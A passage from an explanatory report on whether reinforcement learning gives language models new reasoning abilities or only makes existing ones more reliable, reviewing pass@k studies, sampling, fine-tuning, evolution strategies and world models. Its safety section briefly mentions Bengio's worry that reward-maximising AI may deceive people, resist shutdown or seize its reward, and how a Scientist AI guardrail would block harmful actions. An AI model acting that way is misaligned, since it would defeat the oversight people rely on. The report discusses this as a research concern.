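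Yue and colleagues found that distillation had a different effect. A small model trained on answers by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every *k* they tried. This shows that the small model could learn more than it had in pretraining. It doesn't settle what RL can create, because the teacher had itself learned by RL, starting from a much larger base model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods. They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might change the result.

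### What pass@k measures

A high pass@k shows that a model can reach right answers within k attempts, but some of those answers may be lucky. Every answer in AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the RL-trained model. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

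The measure also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every possible string of text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write anything, including a proof of a theorem it knows nothing about. But failure in 128 attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes asking what a model can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, searching and training. Training that makes such behaviour more likely counts as elicitation, while training that brings new behaviour within the budget counts as creation, whether it uses rewards or examples.

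By this standard, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose every step of a task must be right, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes 50 steps in a row about once in 200 attempts, and 200 steps about once in 1.4 billion. If RL raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it completes 50 steps 61% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. The model could already do each step, but the 200-step task has gone from impossible in practice to feasible. Tests of short, single-answer problems can't detect this kind of gain.

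Under pass@k, a problem also counts as solved if any of the *k* attempts is right, even if nobody has identified which one. That is fair where a program can check every attempt. But a person who asks for medical advice can't check 128 answers, so an improvement at *k* = 1 helps them much more.

### Small changes with large effects

A simple formula shows how merely reweighting existing answers could produce gains as large as R1-Zero's. Suppose that training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu use the standard result that the best possible policy is then

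$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model gives it 96% of the time, but if the base model gives it once in a billion attempts, the trained model gives it only about once in 45,000.

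Developers often make the penalty tiny or leave it out. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a coefficient of 0.001 and measured drift from a recent version of the model, replacing that version every 400 steps. Sampling then limits training more than the penalty does, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

Studies of what changes inside the model also suggest that short RL runs mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model failed these problems when it always chose the most probable next token, but when it sampled instead, it solved 23.5% of them with one attempt, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64. RL had therefore not made any of these problems solvable for the first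 time. However, the problems were easy, and the test could not have revealed a gain on problems that the model still failed to solve after RL.

In a related model, the team found that RL had mainly strengthened internal features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they added those features to the base model without any RL, the share of answers that were both right and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. The share of right answers regardless of formatting changed much less. But another 2,000 steps of RL raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning itself.

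Some gains don't even need a meaningful reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that models from Alibaba's Qwen family can get better at mathematics with random rewards if all the training questions are mathematical. Random rewards on a narrow set of questions strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and these models already tended to do mathematics well. After similar training, a model from another family, OLMo, fell from 86% to about 32% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Most of the models in this dispute are Qwen models, so their gains from RL, or lack of them, may not be typical.

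### Problems just out of reach

None of these researchers knew exactly what their models had seen in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed that uncertainty by training models of 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the pass@k study.) They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in it, and the same arithmetic could appear in a story about a zoo or a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

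The models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with RL on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used, which matches the findings of Yue and colleagues. On harder problems, the results depended on the RL data. RL training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL training on problems that were already easy, or so hard that the model earned almost no reward, was much less effective.

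Zhang and colleagues therefore think that the two sides have studied different problems. Standard tests of mathematics and programming resemble much of what a base model has read, so RL adds little there except reliability. RL can extend a model's abilities when the problems are just beyond what pretraining covered.

RL could carry a skill over to a new setting only if the pretraining data had included enough examples of that setting. In a second experiment, the models learned during pretraining to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story. They saw a second kind of story only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were. All the models then had the same RL on both kinds. RL failed to carry the skill over when the second kind had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in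 the second kind of story, because those few simple examples were enough to connect the new setting to a skill they already had.

The team also compared RL with more training on worked solutions, using the same amount of extra computing. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, models that spent most or all of it on worked solutions did better than those that spent most of it on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything in either kind of extra training, models did best when they spent a little of it on worked solutions and then the rest on RL. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that RL does something better than worked solutions do. But the models were tiny and the problems were all arithmetic, where harder problems need more of the same operations rather than a new idea.

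### Rewards for part of the way

When a model never writes a right answer, a reward for getting partly there can still give it something to learn from. Clay and colleagues tried this on a deliberately artificial task, which was to write a particular line from a film. They first rewarded only the exact line:

| Model | Wrote the line before RL | After RL with a reward for the exact line only |
|---|---|---|
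| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in size as well as in starting success rate, but much of the pattern is explained by how often a group of answers contains at least one success, because the model learns nothing from a group without one. At a success rate of 3.52%, about 44% of groups of 16 answers contain a success, compared with only about 7% at 0.48%.

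The team then gave partial credit, with more credit the fewer letters had to change to turn the model's text into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to nearly 50%. The effect was larger on one AIME problem, which a model had solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding the final answer raised that rate to 10.2%, and giving credit for each of five steps on the way raised it to 92.2%.

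Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, if the reward is detailed and accurate enough, but their results support a weaker claim. The film line was rare but within the small model's reach, since a 0.48% chance per attempt gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers first trained models to avoid the target altogether, no kind of reward led to even one exact success, although the mathematics model relearned some steps. The step rewards for the AIME problem also required someone to know the solution already.

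### The base-model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (August 2026) proved how much difference step-by-step rewards can make. In their setting, an answer is a sequence of *N* steps with *c* choices at each, and only one sequence is right. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole sequence is right and 0 otherwise. With step-by-step rewards, the learner can check after each step whether the answer is right so far.

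A combination lock with six dials of ten digits works the same way. If it gives no sign until it opens, someone who tries random codes needs a million attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 60 attempts are enough on average, ten for each dial. A base model that is usually right at each step is in a much better position, but long answers defeat it too:

| Steps (*N*) | Random choice among 10, outcome reward | Random choice among 10, step rewards | 90% right at each step, outcome reward | 90% right at each step, step rewards |
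|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 1,000 | 38,000 | 111 |

The numbers are the average attempts needed to find one right answer, with each step's check counted as an attempt under step rewards. The theorem concerns the harder job of learning to answer new questions, but the same contrast appears. To bring the error rate down to *ε*, the number of rewards that the learner has to ask for is, in the worst case, about

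$$\frac{c^N + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ with outcome rewards, and }\; \frac{Nc + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ with step rewards.}$$

Here *γ* measures how clearly the right next step stands out from the wrong ones, and the formulas leave out logarithmic factors. The first formula grows exponentially with the length of the answer, and the second grows linearly.

A good base model avoids the worst case on questions it can sometimes answer. If it gives the right answer with probability *α*, the exponential term shrinks to about 1/*α*. But suppose that a base model has a fair chance on 95% of questions and does no better than random guessing on the other 5%. RL with outcome rewards can quickly cut the error rate to about 5%, but reducing it further may take an exponential number of attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier, and they proved that no way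 of using outcome rewards avoids it in the worst case. Better pretraining helps only if it includes enough worked examples for the base model to reach the lower error rate without RL.

The prediction was tested on a small simulated model that takes 128 steps and chooses among 32 options at each. On four of the 32 types of question, the model started with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Training with outcome rewards left the success rate at zero on all four, while training with step rewards raised their average success rate.

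Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a simplified model that adjusts only its last layer, a single acceptable answer to each question, and perfectly accurate step rewards. Real questions usually have many good answers, and what a model learns from easier problems can help with harder ones. For example, Zhang and colleagues' models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations and improved on those with 15 to 20. The worst case therefore doesn't predict how real training will go, but it does explain why a model that starts from nothing gets stuck when only its final answers are rewarded.

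Rewarding individual steps requires a way to judge them. A program can check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, but a valid line may still lead nowhere, and the theorem requires a judge that can detect this. Developers can train a network as the judge, but DeepSeek decided against that for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because a model in a long RL run tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly. When the right steps are known, rewarding them helps, but the gain can be modest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rewards for correct steps raised pass@1 on the harder problems by 4–5%.

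### Parts of a solution and whole solutions

A model may have every skill that a solution needs and still never combine them. Qu (2026) uses this distinction in *Primitives and Paths* to reconcile the studies. Before RL, researchers can measure whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part separately. If it can do both, RL should mostly make success more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can carry out the parts but rarely produces a complete solution, it may learn to combine them through RL. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through RL to apply one to the result of the other. If the model can't carry out the parts either, RL has little to reinforce, and the model probably needs more examples first.

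Qu tested this on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The problems required two to four operations in a row, with both kinds included. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| What the model had learned from examples | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
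|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Even when the model knew both operations perfectly, RL helped only after it had begun to produce some complete solutions. RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 0% to 47.6% without any combined examples, but Qu found in the training records that before RL it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to begin improving the model.

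The scheme fits the studies well, though loosely in places. Three small models and two operations on digits are little evidence for a general account, and natural problems don't divide neatly into known parts. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the separate skills predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. Some models learned to use the second operation inside longer problems while failing every test of it alone. The developers of the leading models also run RL at a far larger scale, where these limits may shift.

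Qu's table is also relevant to whether RL is needed at all. The 300 combined examples took the model from 0% to 75.1% before RL began, a larger gain than RL added. Zhang and colleagues' worked solutions had a similar effect on problems of moderate difficulty. Where people or other models can write such examples, RL is an alternative to ordinary imitation, and some researchers have matched its results by using better methods of sampling from the base model. RL should have the greatest advantage on problems whose solutions a program can check but nobody can yet write down.

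## Can the same abilities be reached without reinforcement learning?

If RL mostly makes a base model's occasional successes more frequent, a method that needs less compute might do the same. Any such method needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. It can use the base model's own probabilities, copy a teacher, run a checker or predict the results of actions. This choice largely determines whether the method avoids RL or still depends on RL done elsewhere.

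### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Base models tend to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, exploit this without any training. Instead of drawing an answer *y* with its ordinary probability *p*(*y*), they try to draw it with a probability proportional to

$$p(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

They use *α* = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

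Developers already sharpen each token's probabilities separately, which they call low-temperature sampling. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers instead favours openings that lead to one highly likely solution. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Let" 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "Try", followed by one of six equally likely continuations. With *α* = 2, sharpening the first word alone compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 0.6² = 0.36, so the model starts with "Try" 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the model starts with "Let" 73% of the time.

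Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier point and rewrites everything from there. It keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on how probable it finds each one, and makes ten such attempts before starting the next block. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
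|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, this sampling recovered 87% of RL's gain, and low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra compute, recovered 67%. The answers also stayed more varied than the RL-trained model's, so pass@k was higher for every *k* above 1. The paper's most dramatic result, on HumanEval, is less informative because that RL run made the model worse. The Phi-3.5 model scored 21.3% before RL training, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with sampling instead.

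The model has to generate about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer at Karan and Du's average answer length of 679 tokens. This multiple grows with the length of the answer, and with the same settings it would reach about 260 for a 20,000-token answer. Sampling repeats this extra work every time anyone uses the model, whereas RL's computation is done once, during training. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by rewriting only near the points where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

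Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show how close this is to RL. They take the earlier formula for the best policy under RL with a penalty, $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and set the reward *r* to the model's own log-probability for the answer. The formula then becomes

$$\pi_{\text{base}}\; e^{(\log \pi_{\text{base}})/\beta} = \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

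which is the sharpened distribution, with *α* = 4 corresponding to *β* = 1/3. So Karan and Du's sampler aims at the policy that RL would produce if it rewarded confidence. It does avoid RL in the narrow sense, since no weight changes and nobody checks an answer. But it helps only where confidence goes with being right, and it makes a confident mistake more common. Tomihari and Sato also trained models on their own sharpened answers, which matched or beat the sampling at a much lower cost per answer.

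The benefit of power sampling seems to come from picking answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and may not come from sharpening. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the existing samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of them scored 70.6% on MATH500. A much simpler method, which writes 16 answers in parallel and regularly replaces the least probable with copies of the most probable, scored 70.0%. Training the same model to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully made its answers too short, because a short text has a higher total probability than a long one.

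### Two tokens at the start of a reply

An even smaller intervention can be enough. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, wrote the first two tokens of each reply and let the base model continue. Starting Olmo-3-7B's replies with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised its score on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by RL. Starting Qwen3-14B's replies with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL-trained counterpart.

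The researchers found these openings without using correct answers. They took 20 that the model was already likely to write and chose the one after which its repeated answers to the same problem agreed most often. Olmo's average reply grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the opening, but the opening helped even when replies with and without it had the same token limit.

RL had much the same effect. In the team's own run, it raised the probability that Olmo would begin this way from 0.14 to 0.65. The base and RL-trained models' predictions differed most on the first two tokens. After that, they were largely similar given the same preceding text.

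"Okay" works because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the late part of Olmo's pretraining. When the team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those data and repeated that part of the training, the accuracy of replies forced to begin with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Long reasoning examples usually come from models trained by RL, so some of the Olmo base model's skill probably comes from RL done on other models. The team found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. It also compared the openings only with RL applied directly to a base model, which is simpler than the training of most released systems.

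### Copying a teacher that had the reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the models based on Qwen2.5 learned from about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. The model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training the same base model directly by RL, instead of by imitation, for more than 10,000 steps. That model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that scored 50.0%.

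Far fewer examples can be enough. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The resulting model, s1, scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. Another project, LIMO, got similar results from about 800 carefully chosen solutions. With so few examples, the models can't have learned much new mathematics. They more likely learned to apply mathematics from their earlier training in long answers, checking their work as they went.

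These models are counterexamples to the claim that every capable reasoner has to go through RL itself. They don't refute the upstream claim, because their teachers were trained with RL, and the Qwen model that s1 and LIMO started from had already had some RL too. Refuting it would take an equally strong reasoner trained only on text from people and from models without RL. People could in principle write 1,000 long solutions with false starts and corrections, though published solutions usually leave those out.

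Using RL only to train a teacher is much less of a burden than using it for every learner, since one teacher can serve any number of students. But somebody has to produce the first teacher, and a student that only imitates it has no obvious way to become much more capable. DeepSeek thinks progress beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Li and Liu add that the name of a training method doesn't determine what a model can learn from it. Fine-tuning can use answers written by people, found by a search program or approved by a checker.

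### Does fine-tuning memorise where RL generalises?

Chu and colleagues (2025) made a case against imitation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of the scenes. In the card game, for example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance on the unfamiliar versions, while SFT tended to fit the training rules. SFT was still useful before RL because it made the model's output regular enough for RL to work.

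Later papers attributed weak generalisation to how the models were fine-tuned. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models no long reasoning to imitate. It also notes that Huan, Li and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly in their study, which found that RL on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than fine-tuning did. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on suitable data can generalise as well as RL or better.

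The amount of data was unequal too. An RL run may generate millions of answers, while a fine-tuned model often sees a few thousand. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues equalised the amounts for Qwen models. Generalisation improved greatly when they fine-tuned on as many correct answers as the RL run had produced. When they matched the total number of attempts, fine-tuning did as well as RL, and it did better when they also used a careful mixture of data sources.

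This is a strong reply to the slogan but weaker evidence that a developer can do without reward, because someone had to determine which answers were correct. A checker that discards wrong answers gives the same information as a reward of 0 or 1.

RL also tends to damage a model's other abilities less, partly because the model learns from its own answers, which are close to what it would write anyway. Some of RL's apparent benefit may therefore come from interaction rather than reward.

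### Training on your own successes

Hou and colleagues' comparison resembles an older method, STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many questions, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. If it fails a question, it is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.

Expert iteration adds search to imitation. The learner searches many continuations, finds a better move than its first choice, and trains itself to imitate that move. AlphaZero, the best-known success of RL, trained its network to choose moves by this kind of imitation.

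A few lines of algebra show that training on successes is RL. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the success rate on a question is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Sample answers from the model, discard the failures and take an ordinary imitation step on the rest. On average, the step is

$$\frac{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)}{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)} = \frac{\nabla_\theta J}{J}.$$

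The numerator is the policy gradient. Dividing by *J* changes the length of the step for that question but not its direction. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the step is 100 times as long. If we divide by the number of attempts instead of the number of successes, the step is exactly the policy gradient.

The equivalence is exact only for answers newly sampled from the current model, but the departures from it are differences between versions of RL. After several passes over the same saved successes, the model has changed, and those answers are no longer typical of what it produces. The equivalence doesn't cover STaR's hinted solutions, and GRPO also learns from failures, which filtering discards.

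Ordinary fine-tuning fits the same framework less well. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats it as RL with a hidden reward. The policy-gradient formula gives the same update as imitating an answer *y\** if the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for that answer and zero for every other. If the model would have written *y\** once in a million attempts, the implied reward is a million. Such large rewards for unlikely text may be one reason why fine-tuning on somebody else's answers generalises poorly. The paper proposes giving less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

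Return-conditioned models take the reward as an input. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, trains on recorded games labelled with their eventual scores and learns to predict each action from the situation and the score. To use it, the user enters a high target score. It needs no policy gradient, but it needs a reward for every recording.

A model asked to succeed chooses moves as often as they appear among past wins, even if another move is more likely to win. In the chess records from the start of this report, the knight move won a larger share of its games, but the pawn move was more popular and accounts for 300 of the 560 wins. A model asked to play like a winner would therefore push the pawn 54% of the time. Repeatedly retraining it on its own wins would gradually correct this, as in the card game, but that is filtering by results again.

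### Changing the weights at random

Evolution strategies try out changes to the weights instead of varying the answers. In Qiu, Gan and colleagues' *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), each round makes 30 copies of a language model and adds a different random change to each. The copies attempt the problems, and the model then moves towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

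Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the random change to copy *n*, $Z_n$ is how far that copy's reward was above or below average, and *η* is the step size. The method doesn't compute which weights contributed to an answer, so it needs much less memory than ordinary training.

Thirty random directions were enough to guide billions of weights, which had seemed unlikely. On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must make a target number from given numbers, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of three RL runs reached 32.5%. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion weights rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 after 12 hours on 32 GPUs.

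Other tests found that evolution had a smaller lead and caused forgetting. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer Qwen model on Countdown and got 78.6% with evolution and 74.5% with GRPO. They then trained it on four tasks in turn, using a shorter version of the evolution method to limit forgetting. Evolution still moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO did. The evolution-trained model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO-trained model's rose to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found marked forgetting. Most of the weight movement under evolution is random drift in directions that don't matter for the task being trained but can matter for others.

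Evolution is a form of RL under this report's definition, because rewards determine every change to the weights. Qiu and colleagues present it as an alternative to RL.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, skipped even the gradual improvement. They made thousands of randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among their outputs. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and another standard RL method for the same training compute. The method needs 50 answers to every question, and some of the gain came from better formatting. They also found that the share of random changes that improve a model rises with its size, while a network without pretraining has almost no good solutions nearby. After strong pretraining, many ways of using a reward will work. The experiment still used a reward to pick the 50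 copies, so it is evidence against needing a particular RL algorithm, but not against needing a reward.

### Planning with a learned world model

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, has argued for years that RL should play a small part. He compares intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the bulk and RL is the cherry on top. A reward gives the learner one number after many actions, while every second of video gives it a great deal to predict. Trial and error in the physical world is also slow and sometimes fatal.

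LeCun's alternative is to learn a world model by prediction and use it to plan. The system considers several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one that is expected to end closest to its goal. He would keep RL for cases where a plan turns out differently from the prediction, mainly to correct the world model or the part that evaluates outcomes.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the programme's best-known test on robots. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract features of the hidden parts of a scene, rather than individual pixels. Meta then trained it on about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements. Neither dataset included rewards. Given a picture of the goal, the system sampled sequences of movements, kept those with the best predicted results and sampled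 again near them. It then made the first move and planned again. In laboratories that did not appear in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts.

Planning was slow, at about 16 seconds per move, and longer tasks needed pictures of the intermediate steps. LeWorldModel, from LeCun and colleagues in March 2026, plans up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models, though on much simpler simulated tasks. It has only about 15 million weights and learns directly from pixels.

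This approach avoids RL more completely than filtering or evolution does. It needs a measure of distance from the goal, but uses it only to select actions, never to change the weights. Someone still had to drive the robot arm to make the recordings, so collecting the data requires interaction. The main technical danger is that the planner, which searches for actions with good predicted results, will choose actions whose results the model overestimates. The passive Atari player had the same weakness, which a little practice of its own effectively remedied. The robot results show that short movements can be achieved without RL, but they are a long way from general ability.

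### Why the answer matters for safety

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to build capable AI that doesn't pursue reward. He worries that a system trained to maximise reward may learn to deceive people, resist being switched off or seize control of its reward. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories and reporting a probability. The system has no goals in the world and takes no actions there. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

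The proposal depends on reaching strong abilities without reinforcement learning. If that is impossible, the guardrail will be weaker than the agents it has to check.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects systems that only answer questions to lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People want results, not advice on how to get them, and having a person approve each step slows everything down. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the speed.

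Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run, how long to think about a question and when to look something up. A medical trial that shifts patients towards the treatments still in doubt yields more information than one with a fixed plan, and a learner that directs its own studies should benefit in the same way. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best question-answerer, since an agent can always decline to act and simply answer questions.

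R1-Zero offers some support, since RL taught it to spend more tokens on reasoning. But the proof compares the best possible systems, and training may not find the best possible agent. The proof also doesn't show that a system has to learn these choices from reward. Developers select training data, a fixed rule can pick the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and two tokens were enough to start longer reasoning in Olmo. Gwern, too, calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". One can accept that agents will be useful and still think that most of their intelligence will come from prediction on fixed data, with a small amount of RL to direct it.

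Bengio's best reply is that a guardrail only has to judge the actions agents propose, not outperform agents at acting. Judging may be easier, and the guardrail can use extra computing power for it. It could also design experiments by calculating which result would best distinguish between its theories, without any stake in the outcome. Economic pressure is a real obstacle, but governments can require safeguards that companies wouldn't adopt on their own.

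Gwern's best reply is that a good enough predictor already contains an agent. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, yet it could play the part of an agent. Even if training leaves out reward, someone can ask such a system what a brilliant strategist would do next, carry out the answer and ask again. Bengio and his colleagues try to guard against this by having the system treat a sentence as evidence about why someone wrote it, instead of learning to continue it in the writer's voice.

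Bengio's group has suggested training such a system as a generative flow network, a method closely related to RL. The network builds an explanation step by step and receives a score for how simple the explanation is and how well it fits the data. So Scientist AI might well use RL in this report's narrow sense, but it has to avoid rewards for changing the world, such as a reward for completing a task on somebody's computer. A reward for a correct proof is close to the kind of score that Bengio would allow.

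## Could reinforcement learning be enough on its own?

Bengio would allow rewards for good explanations and little else, but some leading RL researchers expect that a single reward could produce every ability general intelligence requires, given a good enough learner and a rich enough world. If they are right, RL would be sufficient for AGI without pretraining on human text or a list of tasks, though other approaches might also work.

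### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, set out the best-known version of this view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts in an environment about as complex as the natural world and receives a single reward, such as a measure of hunger or cleanliness.
2. Nobody can earn much reward in such an environment without perception, memory, planning, language and social skill.
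3. An agent that maximises its reward there must therefore have those abilities.
4. A powerful agent that learns by trial and error can, in practice, get close enough to the maximum.
5. Such an agent would therefore be an AGI.

A squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead rivals who might steal them. A reward can also determine which mistakes matter. For example, mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker, a difference that a standard test of picture recognition doesn't measure.

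A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by giving a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that many ordinary rewards would be enough to produce a wide range of abilities. Suppose an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company.

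"Reward is Enough" presents the fourth step as a conjecture and gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It also argues that the alternatives fall short. Prediction alone doesn't choose actions, imitating people serves human goals in human environments, and a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The paper suggests that RL agents may be the only feasible solution in very complex environments. This claim of necessity is weaker than the rest of the argument, since LeCun's planner, for example, chooses actions without RL.

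### AIXI, the idealised case

AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, shows what reward maximisation could achieve with unlimited computing power. It treats every possible computer program as a theory of its environment. A program *q* that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simple theories count for more. Write $a$ for an action and $x$ for what the agent then receives, an observation together with a reward $r$. At step *t*, AIXI chooses the action

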